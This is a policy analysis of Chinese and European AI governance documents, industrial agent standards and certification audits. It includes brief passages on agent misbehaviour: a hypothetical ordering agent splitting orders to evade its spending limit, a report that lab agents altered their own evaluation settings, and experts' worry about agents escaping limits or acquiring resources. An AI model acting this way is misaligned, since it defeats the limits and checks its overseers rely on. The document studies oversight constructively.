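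In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published a general plan to spread AI through the economy. In January 2026 MIIT and seven other bodies applied the plan to factories in the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (MIIT, 2026). "Implementation opinions" are policy documents in which ministries set goals for local governments, standards committees and companies. These set no penalties for companies. Their targets for 2027 include 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses to copy elsewhere.

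Item 15 calls for five committees, including the three above, to cooperate on standards for security, governance, ethics, hardware and software, industrial applications and measurement. It does not set a deadline or name any standard they must write.

The ministries want suppliers to build agents into machine tools and industrial robots "to increase autonomous decision-making, analysis, and execution capabilities". They also want a graded management system for agents, with ways to register them, check their identity and control what they can access. Access control could, for example, keep an agent that places orders out of the payroll system, but it would not affect what the agent tries to achieve with the systems it can reach.

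The two items on safety deal mostly with deepfakes, data protection, attacks on models, false outputs and the reporting of risks. Elsewhere in the document, safety often means using AI to monitor people and equipment. The ministries want models that detect dangerous behavior by food factory workers in real time, and they also ask for safety monitoring in chemical plants. These systems could prevent injuries, but they do not supervise the AI itself.

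### ISO/IEC 42001 in Chinese

China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as GB/T 45081-2024, a recommended national standard that was issued and took effect on 28 November 2024. The adoption is probably identical. In the English preview of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), the foreword reports only "minimal editorial changes", which normally indicates an identical adoption in Chinese standards, and the one change it lists is a shorter title. The clause numbers and four annexes also match the original. The preview calls the text "equivalent to" the international one, but it is a machine translation, which probably explains the looser word.

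Huawei, the humanoid robot maker UBTECH and a subsidiary of the automation company Rockwell were among the companies in China that helped draft the standard. But it is an identical adoption of the international standard, so they could not change its substance. The operator of a certified warehouse in China, as in India or Germany, sets its own objectives, chooses its own tests and treats human override as guidance rather than a requirement.

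### What the manufacturing opinions ask of a factory

The second appendix to the manufacturing opinions is a 29-point guide for individual companies. It covers models more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because several points concern how to choose, adapt and test one.

Point 13 asks companies to choose models by measurable indicators that reflect both the intended use and their "business objectives". For production, it suggests overall efficiency, the share of products that pass inspection, missed warnings and false alarms. Counting missed warnings helps with safety because it would expose a camera system that scores well on accuracy by never reporting anyone.

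For maintenance, the suggested indicators are the accuracy of failure predictions and lower costs. None of the indicators covers injuries, workload or how often staff have to correct the system. The list is advice, so a company can add indicators for these.

For production scheduling, Point 16 recommends further training the model on the factory's own records so that it allocates resources as conditions change and makes core tasks more efficient. Unlike the international management standard, the point gives the model a goal, which is output, but it sets no limit on how the model may pursue that goal.

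The records can also give a model a goal that nobody chose. Suppose a supervisor spent three years giving the heaviest boxes to the picker who never complained. A model trained on those records to predict good assignments may learn to do the same, because that picker moved heavy boxes quickly. The company would have followed the guide, and its efficiency figures would look good.

Before relying on a model, companies should test it in real production conditions to make sure it works effectively, though there is no pass mark (point 18). Point 20 adds regular checks on accuracy, use of computing power, speed, cost, security and stability.

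Point 25 comes closest to a behavioural test for safety. In it, the ministries "encourage" companies to test large industrial models regularly for hallucination (confident but false output), accuracy and robustness. This is weaker than guidance in a standard, because a company can ignore it without departing from anything it has claimed to follow. In the same point, the ministries also ask for filters on an AI system's inputs and outputs. Much like the safety cage that engineers build around a learned controller, an output filter could reject a plan that sends more than four trucks into aisle 6 at once, though the company would again have to choose the limit.

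The document has no provision for a person to take over from an AI system or stop it. This is a large omission for a policy that promotes using agents to run machine tools. The drafters may have taken ordinary machine safety for granted, since a robot arm controlled by an agent still needs an emergency stop. But ordinary machine safety addresses physical injuries from equipment, so it doesn't cover an AI planner that has no moving parts and sends its instructions to a headset.

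### Grading models and agents

Several Chinese texts grade AI systems, mostly on ability. *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (国家市场监督管理总局, 2025), the national standard GB/T 45288.2, covers the testing of large models in general rather than industrial AI specifically. Its contents list has two families of metrics, with about seven pages on a model's ability to understand and about three on its ability to generate. A language model that scored well on both could read a supplier's email and write a polite reply, but the headings do not suggest any test of which purchases it would make.

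Standards for agents have to go further because agents take actions. Shanghai's AI industry association (上海市人工智能行业协会) has drafted a standard for grading and evaluating agents' capabilities. The accompanying notes, *《人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2026), say that an evaluation should use real business situations and mainly check whether the agent accurately reaches the business goal and completes the process in compliance with the rules.

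The second half of that test could matter a great deal. An ordering agent that splits an order to get round its spending limit should lose marks even if it reaches its stock target, because it has broken the rules. If it instead reports that it can't reach the target, it has missed the goal but kept to the rules. An evaluator who included this case would be running a tendency test. The idea will survive only if the final standard requires such cases and deducts enough marks for cheating.

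The test in 上海市人工智能行业协会's draft *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法* (2026) does not assess the goal an agent is given. An agent told to cut night-shift staff as far as possible would get full marks for doing so lawfully. The draft's list of principles begins with "value orientation", which could mean ethical values or business value.

Another association, 中国西部开发促进会, which promotes development in western China, is drafting a standard on industrial agents that work together across different companies' platforms. The standard is meant to give buyers comparable results when they select, upgrade and accept systems, according to the association's *《工业智能体跨平台协同评价规范》团体标准编制说明* (2026). The association names four main areas to evaluate: ability to collaborate, effectiveness of collaboration, *anquan* and compatibility. The draft, *工业智能体跨平台协同评价规范* (2026), has a chapter for its system of indicators.

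How an evaluator combines the four areas could matter more than what is in them. Suppose a standard of this kind gave each area equal weight and required an average of 80 out of 100 for a good grade:

| Area | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to collaborate | 95 | 80 |
| Effectiveness | 95 | 80 |
| Safety and security | 45 | 80 |
| Compatibility | 85 | 80 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

Both agents get the same grade, although A is poor on safety and security. A rule that every area must score at least 70 would fail A and leave B's grade unchanged. A factory can tell from a grade that an agent has reached a minimum level of safety only if there is such a rule.

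Other association standards look more like management rules. *工业人工智能（AI）模型开发与部署管理规范* (2025), a draft on developing and deploying industrial AI models, comes from 广西电子商务企业联合会, a federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi. It has chapters on governance and on managing development, deployment and operation. The deployment and operation chapters start on pages 2 and 3, which leaves little space for detailed tests.

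The exception in this group may be *智能体行为安全要求* (English title "Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent"), a 2025 standard from China's software industry association, 中国软件行业协会. Its focus on agents' actions and the word "requirements" in its title suggest it is closer to a product standard than a grading scheme. It took effect on 10 October 2025, is voluntary, and covers agents in general.

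### Robots and the first trial evaluations

China's first industry standard for embodied AI, which took effect on 1 June 2026, sets a common framework, methods and metrics for comparing systems. Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026) describes three groups of abilities: basic capabilities, cognitive reasoning and "full-chain closed-loop capabilities", which seems to mean carrying a task through from perception to action. Testers can use static simulation, dynamic simulation, a real environment or a combination of these.

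Testing in a real environment makes the result more convincing. A robot that stacks boxes perfectly in simulation may drop them when the cardboard is damp. According to the newspaper, current systems can easily fail when their surroundings, or even a single component, change, so a buyer would learn something from tests in several settings that a demonstration cannot show.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) drafted the standard with more than 40 other organisations. Before it took effect, CAICT's AI institute used it for a first round of evaluations. SESEC reported on the round after MIIT/TC1's meeting on 31 December 2025. Six companies completed it, and it covered nine real-world scenarios and seven "ontology types". These are almost certainly seven kinds of robot, because the Chinese word for "ontology" is also the word for a robot's body. SESEC gives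 no scores and does not describe the scenarios, so its report shows that CAICT can run the tests, but not how well the robots did or whether any of them endangered a person.

Six companies is a small group compared with the more than 140 humanoid robot makers that CAICT counts in China. The evaluators also overlap with the committee responsible for the standard. Wei Kai directs the institute that ran the evaluations and is the committee's secretary-general. This overlap is convenient in a new field with few experts, but the results would be more convincing if an outside laboratory repeated some of the tests.

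Wei told the newspaper that assessing stability and reliability in complex environments could provide a "safety guarantee" for large-scale use. Reliability and safety can pull apart, however. Suppose an evaluator measures the share of tasks that a robot completes, and a person steps into the robot's path in 5 of 100 trials:

| | Tasks completed with nobody in the way | Tasks completed with a person in the way | Success rate |
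|---|---|---|---|
| Robot P stops for people | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 95% |
| Robot Q carries on | 95 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Robot Q gets the better score even though it is the one that injures people. An evaluator can avoid this by counting a correct stop as a success or by scoring such trials separately. The same applies to an agent that hands a difficult decision to a person. If the evaluator treats every request for help as a failure, developers will train their agents to ask less often.

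An official template for humanoid robot trials shows how easily a specification can leave this out. The template, 北京市人民政府's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, is not a standard, but it contains a worked example from a battery factory. Workers there plug test connectors carrying several hundred volts into finished battery packs and risk being hurt by sparks. The robot that replaces them has to meet these targets:

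- It recognises sockets, cables and plugs correctly at least 98 per cent of the time.
- It positions the connector to within 0.5 millimetres and 0.5 degrees.
- It finishes each operation within 15 seconds.
- It succeeds in at least 99 per cent of operations.

These targets are good in that anyone can check them with a stopwatch and a gauge. Keeping people away from high voltage also makes the work safer. But at one operation every 15 seconds, a robot performs 1,920 operations in an eight-hour shift, and with a 99 per cent success rate, about 19 of them fail. The example plans for ten robots, so about 190 operations would fail per shift.

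The target does not distinguish between a plug that misses the socket harmlessly and one that damages a live connector. Whoever deals with a failure will also be standing beside a robot and a high-voltage battery pack. A target for dangerous failures, and a rule on how the robot stops and cuts the power before anyone approaches, would cover the part of the job that still puts people at risk.

### Who has the final decision over an agent

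The strongest Chinese wording on human control of agents comes from a policy that the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued jointly on 8 May 2026. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a report by the official news agency Xinhua, describes 19 typical uses, including research, manufacturing and public services. The section on commercial services adds robots for warehousing and distribution.

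Item 6 sorts decisions into those only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take alone. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, users should keep "the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions", and agents should not exceed what users have authorised.

A company could apply this to its ordering agent. Only the purchasing manager could sign a contract with a new supplier. The agent could place an order above 50,000 yuan with the manager's approval, and could reorder packing tape on its own whenever stock ran low. The manager could cancel any of these orders. These limits constrain what the agent may do. They come closer to a rule on what it may pursue than the standards on quality or capability do, because the agent would always have to stay within its authorisation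 when trying to "reach the stock target".

Giving the user the final decision does less to help the picker with the headset. The "user" of a warehouse planner is most naturally the company or the manager who runs it, so the decision belongs to someone who benefits from a faster pace, and the picker takes instructions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also gives the picker no power to refuse, but it at least requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health and safety.

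Several other items deal with intervention. The ministries call for tools that can detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. The same four verbs appear in the Chinese original, which is included in the bilingual text on Sinocism, a newsletter on China. "Recover" goes further than stopping the agent because it includes putting things right afterwards. The ministries also call for built-in rules and guardrails (item 7) and for stronger review, interception and blocking by people and machines together (item 10). In item 8, they list "loss of operational control" as a risk and propose research on how to test agents for security.

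These provisions are mostly instructions to develop something. A supplier whose agent has no way to block a bad order has not broken a rule, because the policy sets no deadline for adding one and no test of whether it works.

Item 11 could eventually bring firmer duties. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, companies assess themselves. Regulators could put a factory in either category, though a chemical plant is more likely than a parcel warehouse to face the stricter rules. Item 3 supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but does not list manufacturing or warehousing.

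Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It also reports a disagreement relevant to industrial agents. Many American experts worry that an agent could escape its limits or acquire resources for itself. Many Chinese experts reply that the Americans are assuming unlimited resources and permissions, when people can always impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access rights and shutdown.

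The Chinese experts have a good point about the ordering agent, if the agent cannot change the software that enforces its spending limit. That is less safe to assume than it used to be, because agents at one American laboratory have altered evaluation settings on the company's own computers. A spending limit also does not protect a picker who has a bad back.

### Ethics review and governance frameworks

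China's rules on AI ethics review are the most binding of the documents outside the industrial series. MIIT and nine other departments issued them on a trial basis on 2 April 2026, and they took effect the same day. MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026) reports that companies that research and develop AI must set up ethics compliance systems. The rules also include provisions on supervision and legal responsibility, according to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities*.

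*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), describes the effect as turning abstract principles into procedural thresholds that companies can carry out and others can check. This fairly describes both the strength and the limit, because a procedure can force a company to consider whether people can control a planner, but reviewers must still decide whether they can.

Article 15 of the published draft shows what reviewers might look at. *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), a commentary in the newspaper 新民晚报, lists the article's five points: fairness, whether the system is "controllable and trustworthy", transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications. The details include robust design, continuous monitoring in operation and logs for tracing a problem to a particular stage. A forklift supplier that kept such logs could use them to answer the European trade unions' question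 about what went wrong with the truck's AI brake.

"Controllable" could mean a stop button, an override or a management process. MIIT's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (in English translation) lets organisations set up their own review committee or hire an outside one. The general science ethics rules, 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), require organisations that work on AI to have a committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. In either case the company chooses its reviewers, much as a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has its own managers approve the remaining risk.

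Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, reports that the final rules single out some projects for more attention, including systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health. A scheduling model less clearly belongs in this group. The rules also mainly address research and development, so they apply even less clearly to a warehouse that only buys such a model.

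The remaining frameworks are less binding. In 2021 a national expert committee published ethical norms for AI that include "ensure controllable and trustworthy" among six basic demands. The announcement, 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), presents them as ethical guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) sets out principles and safety guidelines, chiefly for companies, and version 2.0 followed in 2025. Although TC260 is a standards committee, the framework is not a standard that a product can conform to.

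| Document | Legal force | What the system pursues | Human control | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45081-2024 (ISO/IEC 42001) | Recommended national standard | Company's own objectives | Guidance | Company's choice |
| GB/T 45288.2-2025, large models | Recommended national standard | No heading | No heading | Understanding and generation |
| Embodied AI benchmark | Recommended industry standard | Completing tasks | None reported | Simulated and real environments |
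| Shanghai draft on agents | Draft; voluntary | Business goals, within the rules | None reported | Real business situations |
| "AI + manufacturing" opinions | Policy | Business indicators, mainly efficiency and quality | None | Trial runs; robustness tests encouraged |
| Agent opinions, May 2026 | Policy | Nothing beyond the user's authorisation | User's final decision; blocking | For sensitive sectors, once regulators decide |
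| Ethics review rules, April 2026 | Binding, on trial | Review of the design (draft) | "Controllable and trustworthy" (draft) | Robustness and monitoring (draft) |

### Does grading bring in control?

This material can be read as a division of labour, in which the industrial documents are meant to get AI into factories and other instruments cover control. Item 18 of the manufacturing opinions directly supports this reading, because it tells companies to put the ethics review rules into practice instead of setting ethical requirements of its own. The seven groups in the 2024 guide reflect the same division. On this reading, it is a mistake to fault a robot benchmark for having no clause on overrides.

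The other instruments do not cover most uses of AI in factories. The ethics rules concentrate on developing AI. The agent policy covers the right subject but has little force, and its list of fields for mandatory standards omits manufacturing. A warehouse that buys a planner could satisfy every industrial document, and still nothing outside the series would require that a supervisor be able to reject a route.

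The alternative view is that grading will lead to control requirements by itself. Factories want agents that don't cause accidents, so evaluators will add safety tests, buyers will demand good grades, and the voluntary scheme will become a condition of sale. The Shanghai draft's coverage of compliance and the safety category for agents that work across platforms are signs of this. This is plausible because customers can impose terms faster than regulators can write them.

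Yin Chengxin, who is in charge of planning at the secretariat of the humanoid robot committee, said in an interview with 杨 (2026) that companies voluntarily follow standards that solve a pressing problem, are practical and increase efficiency. An override that slows down a production line seldom increases efficiency, and a grade based on completed tasks gives the supplier no reason to add one.

Yin's committee seems to have drawn the same conclusion. It has begun research on several mandatory national standards and plans "red-line" standards for the main risks of humanoid robots, along with an accident database and pre-market checks. One aim of its safety framework is that "behaviour can be constrained", which concerns the robot itself rather than its manufacturer's paperwork. If the final standards turn this aim into limits that inspectors can test, they would be stricter and easier to enforce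 than the policy on agents.

These standards may take a while. Yin says the technology changes by the month and sometimes by the week, and the 2025 report on smart manufacturing lists the slow pace of standards as one of three main problems. Limits on maximum force or stopping distance will probably come first, because committees can set them without knowing what next year's models will look like.

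Humanoid robots are also a small part of industrial AI. According to figures from the market research firm IDC in the same issue of the newspaper, China's market for industrial embodied AI was worth about 5.74 billion yuan in 2025, and conventional industrial robots made up most of it. Planners and ordering agents have no body. Unless regulators decide that factories are a key industry for agents, humanoid robots will have mandatory limits on their behaviour well before software that gives people instructions does.

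## Quality management, documentation and what a certificate shows

Quality management means planning how to do a piece of work, recording what happened, checking the records against the plan and correcting what went wrong. Factories have practised it for decades, mostly under ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. Suppose a warehouse requires a manager to approve every change to its route planner's settings and a technician to log it. An internal audit finds three unlogged changes. The manager learns that the night shift had no access to the log, fixes that and later checks again. The quality management system has worked well, although nobody has assessed whether the new settings were good.

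ISO/IEC 42001 consists mostly of this kind of provision, and a count of its verbs gives a rough idea of how much.

### Counting the verbs

In the Bureau of Indian Standards copy of ISO/IEC 42001, 25 of the 38 controls in Table A.1 require a company to "document" something.

| What the control requires | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, identify or specify something and document it | 19 | Objectives for responsible use (A.9.3) |
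| Document something and also act on it | 6 | Data quality (A.7.4) |
| Set up or review policies, processes and roles | 7 | A process for reporting concerns (A.3.3) |
| Provide information, logs or a reporting channel | 4 | Event logs (A.6.2.8) |
| Ensure something about use or customers | 2 | Use as intended (A.9.4) |

A company can therefore meet half of the controls by making a decision and writing it down. Only five controls have "ensure" as a main verb, which commits the company to a result. Under one of these, A.7.4, data must meet quality requirements that the company writes itself.

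None of the 38 controls specifies how a model must behave. The control on event logs comes closest to setting a fixed requirement for the system itself. It lets the company decide when the system should keep logs, but logging must be on at least while the system is in use.

Counting verbs is a crude method, since one requirement to "ensure" something can take a company more work than writing ten documents. The count also leaves out the main clauses, which require a company to repeat its risk assessments, carry out its risk treatment plan and verify that the plan works. The company still decides what counts as working. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a data protection officer's guide to the standard, Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and notes that companies can choose what they monitor and measure.

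### The statement of applicability

Under clause 6.1.3, a company writes a statement of applicability that lists the controls it needs to address its own risks. It gives its reasons for including controls and for leaving out any in Table A.1. A company can leave out a control if, for example, its risk assessment found the control unnecessary, but it cannot opt out of the main clauses, 4 to 10.

A warehouse that buys a finished planner might write these entries:

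| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.7.3, acquisition of data | Excluded | The supplier trains the model |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Excluded | The supplier tests the planner |
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Included | Traffic differs from site to site |

The first exclusion is sound, but the second is weak because the supplier has never tested the planner in this building. An auditor could challenge the second if the warehouse's risk assessment lists collisions in crowded aisles as a serious risk. If the assessment rates that risk as low, the exclusion follows from it, and the auditor would have to dispute the assessment instead.

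A buyer who sees only the certificate doesn't know which controls are behind it. The standard requires the necessary controls to be available to interested parties "as appropriate", so a customer can ask for the statement that lists them and the company can decline. A customer with any bargaining power should make providing the statement a condition of the contract.

### What Article 17 and EN 18286 add

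Article 17 of the AI Act offers the provider of a high-risk system no list of optional controls. The European Commission's *Article 17* page sets out thirteen aspects that every provider's quality management system must include. Some overlap with ISO/IEC 42001, such as data management and the responsibilities of staff. Others go further:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the provider handles modifications
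- procedures for examination, testing and validation before, during and after development, with their frequency
- monitoring of the system after sale
- procedures for reporting serious incidents

This is still quality management, and the provider must document all of it in "written policies, procedures and instructions". The provider can implement these aspects in proportion to its size, but a small company must still ensure the same level of protection. The main difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is that the quality management system must ensure compliance with the Act, so even a well-organised system fails if it lets an unlawful product through. This difference in goals is one reason the European Commission asked for a new standard.

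Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286 in *EN 18286*, a set of slides for BSI, which publishes standards and sells certification. They say that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines the organisation, while EN 18286 covers the regulatory conformity of a defined set of AI systems. They find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. This slightly overstates the gap, since control A.8.5 requires a company to determine and document its obligations to report to interested parties, which can include regulators. However, the standard contains no procedure for that reporting.

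Quality in EN 18286 means compliance with the Act, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes customers' expectations, according to a note in the iTeh Standards sample of the October 2025 draft. A warehouse's satisfaction with a scheduler that gets more work out of each shift therefore doesn't count towards quality under the European definition.

In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith writes that the rules for harmonised standards also bar drafters from letting a provider choose arbitrarily, for example by selecting from a list of controls as in ISO/IEC 42001. But for each essential requirement, clause 4.4.3 of the draft standard lets the provider use a cited harmonised standard, another standard or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a fall detector maker that relies on an in-house solution based on a thorough risk assessment. So a provider can decide how to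 meet the human oversight requirement, but cannot declare in writing that it doesn't apply.

The draft's definition of validation is relevant to a model's objective. Validation means verifying that requirements are met and that they are "adequate for an intended purpose". If a provider's requirement is "maximise picks" and the intended purpose is safe routing, someone applying this definition should notice the mismatch. But the clause on verification and validation is only about a page long, which leaves little room for detail on training objectives.

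For most high-risk systems, no outside auditor will check any of this. Most providers verify their own quality management system, as adamleonsmith explains. A notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority, examines it mainly for biometric identification. BSI wrongly tells customers in one of its slides that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. A supplier of software that ranks warehouse workers could waste money paying for an assessment it doesn't need, though it may still choose an outside audit to reassure buyers.

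### Following an audit

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 normally follows the general rules for management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Auditors first review the company's documents and check whether it is ready for the second stage, in which they visit, interview staff and compare records with practice. They return at least once a year, and the company must recertify every three years.

At the warehouse, an auditor might start with the risk assessment for the planner, see that it lists congestion in aisle 6 as a risk, and look up the measure the company chose, such as a weekly review of near misses. The auditor then asks for the reviews from March and June, and asks a supervisor on the floor what happened after the June reviews. If the supervisor has never heard of them, the company's practice doesn't match its documents, and a good auditor will investigate further.

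Auditors work from samples. Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 incident records and never investigated 10 of them. An auditor who picks 20 records at random has about an 82 per cent chance of missing all 10. If the warehouse had neglected 300, the chance of missing them all would be less than 1 in 1,000. An audit is therefore likely to find widespread neglect but can easily miss a rare lapse, even one that leads to an injury.

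When a company has many sites, auditors also sample the sites. Under IAF MD 1, a common accreditation rule, they visit roughly the square root of the number of sites in the initial audit, so they would visit 5 of a logistics firm's 25 similar warehouses. ISO/IEC 42006 has its own clause on multi-site sampling, which may change that number for AI.

A nonconformity is the "non-fulfilment of a requirement", and the requirement can come from the standard or from the company's own rules.

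| What the auditor finds | Nonconformity? |
|---|---|
| The company excluded a control without giving a reason | Yes, clause 6.1.3 |
| The trucks now run faster, a significant change, and nobody repeated the risk assessment | Yes, clause 8.2 |
| The company's own rule says two people approve a new setting, and one did | Yes, if the rule is part of its management system |
| The reward values a hard stop at only 1.5 picks | No |
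| Hard stops have doubled, still within the limit the company set | No |

Clause 10.2 requires the company to correct a nonconformity, deal with its consequences, look for its cause, and check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. Certifiers usually grade nonconformities as major or minor. They withhold the certificate until the company has corrected any major ones, but may accept a plan for correcting minor ones.

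The search for causes is the most useful part and could lead to the reward function, but it begins only when a rule has been broken. If a truck hits a picker while everyone is following the procedures, there may be no nonconformity to investigate. Clause 8.1 narrows this gap a little by requiring the company to consider corrective action whenever its controls do not achieve the intended results.

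### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

Auditing an AI management system takes knowledge that a typical ISO 9001 auditor lacks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a new market in which certifiers' staff need to meet specific competence criteria.

The final draft has clauses on conflicts of interest, auditors' knowledge and experience, outside technical experts, remote audits and suspending certificates, according to the contents list in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). Technical competence takes up the most space of these topics, so the drafters evidently saw it as a weak point. The headings don't show how much an auditor must know about machine learning.

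A marked-up draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025) has a normative annex on audit time. One heading refers to the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, and another to factors for adjusting the time. Headcount is a sensible starting point for checking whether staff follow procedures, but a poor guide to danger. For example, three people may run a planner that directs forty trucks, while sixty maintain a chatbot for customer complaints. The chatbot will get the longer audit unless the adjustment factors give a lot of weight to risk.

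These requirements apply to certifiers, and accreditation bodies can use them as criteria for approving certifiers. An unaccredited body that issues a certificate may not have been checked against them, so Davies advises companies to use a certifier registered with their national accreditation body.

### A planner with complete records and a bad reward

Suppose a supplier rewards the planner for picks and sets the penalty for hard braking too low. With the figures used earlier, this causes 40 extra hard stops per shift. The records are complete and include the formula, the engineer who chose the penalty, the trials that gave the best throughput, an impact assessment that mentions pickers, and a manager's signature accepting the remaining risk.

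| Document | Could the planner pass? |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, and its Chinese adoption | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | There is nothing to pass, because it is guidance |
| EN 18286, planner not high-risk | Yes, but the certificate would say little |
| EN 18286 and Article 17, planner high-risk | Possibly, with more ways to fail |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor might suggest reviewing the penalty but could not refuse the certificate because of it. The auditor could refuse the certificate if the company had adopted a limit on hard stops and exceeded it without reacting. As with overrides, this gives companies a perverse incentive not to set strict rules for themselves.

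The approved EN 18286 is "primarily intended" for organisations that supply high-risk systems, according to the scope given by iTeh Standards. A supplier of an ordinary planner could still ask for an audit against it. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47 per cent of the clauses for such a provider, and another 37 per cent with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent are the regulatory core. They also warn that, because an ordinary planner has few of the Act's requirements to meet, the quality being certified shrinks towards "an empty statement" without clear declarations about what was assessed.

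If the planner also assigned jobs on the basis of workers' behaviour, it would be high-risk, and from December 2027 its provider would have to manage the risks to the people affected. The provider would need criteria for acceptable risk, tests against thresholds set beforehand and monitoring after sale. Someone could ask about the hard stops at each of these steps. But the provider writes the criteria, and an auditor who finds a reasoned criterion, a test and a pass mark will seldom overrule them. Even with a certificate, the planner itself would not be presumed to meet the requirements on risk or accuracy, so an authority could still act against it.

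### Does certification change outcomes?

No study appears to have measured whether certification to ISO/IEC 42001 changes how AI systems behave or how many people they harm. The standard dates from December 2023, and few companies have held a certificate for long. The best evidence is research on older management standards, much of it by Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School and his co-authors.

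Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with those that did not. Adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The companies did well and their workers benefited modestly, as one would expect of a standard aimed at customers.

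OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a workplace safety management standard. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' data with US government injury data in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* They found that the standard attracted workplaces that were already safer, and that certification then reduced injury and illness cases by about 20 per cent.

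Those two findings are separate, but a buyer can easily confuse them. Suppose ordinary warehouses have 10 injuries a year and those about to seek a certificate have 8. Certification cuts the 8 by a fifth, to 6.4. Certified warehouses then have 3.6 fewer injuries than ordinary ones, but only 1.6 of that difference comes from certification. The other 2 come from selection, because better-run firms are more likely to apply. The whole difference is useful to a buyer choosing a supplier, because the certificate is still a sign of a more careful company. Only the 1.6 matters to a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory, because careless companies would then have to certify too.

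In some studies, certified companies perform better only because stronger companies are more likely to seek certification. Heras, Dick and Casadesús (2002), in *ISO 9000 Registration's Impact on Sales and Profitability*, followed 400 certified and 400 uncertified companies in the Basque Country. The certified companies performed better, but they had done so before they registered, and the researchers found no improvement afterwards.

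Matching reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a company may seek a certificate in the same year that it hires a better safety manager, and no data set records that. Random assignment does remove it. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used inspections that California's safety regulator had assigned at random to some workplaces in hazardous industries. Injuries at 409 inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to 409 similar ones, and injury costs fell by 26 per cent. The inspectors looked at the workplace itself and could impose penalties, so this is evidence for inspecting conditions, not for auditing records. The larger figure for OHSAS 18001 does not show that certificates work better, because those companies had volunteered.

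It is unclear how far the 20 per cent would carry over to AI. A safety management system has one main outcome, which most employers already count. ISO/IEC 42001 covers fairness, privacy, safety and whatever else the company selects, so two certified firms may be improving different things. A warehouse that tracked near misses could plausibly see an effect like that of OHSAS 18001, but probably not if it tracked the share of staff who had read the AI policy instead.

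### Who pays the auditor

Companies choose and pay their certifiers, who would like to keep them as clients. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

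*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them, when they had audited the factory before, and when they had less training. The conflict-of-interest clause in ISO/IEC 42006 addresses the right problem, but a rule on impartiality is weaker than not letting clients choose their auditors. A retailer that wants reliable information about its logistics firm could pay for the audit itself.

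### The case for process standards

Without records, investigators may have to guess at the cause of an accident. Suppose a truck stops so abruptly that its load falls on a picker. Investigators find in the change log that someone lowered the braking penalty nine days earlier, in the event log that hard stops rose the same evening, and in the approval record the name of the manager who agreed to the change. They can then restore the old setting and look for the same change at other sites. Product tests passed on delivery would not provide this information.

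Process standards also help make clear which company is responsible for what. Control A.10.2 requires a company to ensure responsibilities are allocated between itself and its suppliers, partners and customers, and Article 17 requires a provider to have an accountability framework for its own management and staff. According to CEN-CENELEC, the European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped draft EN 18286, argued for clear requirements on accountability.

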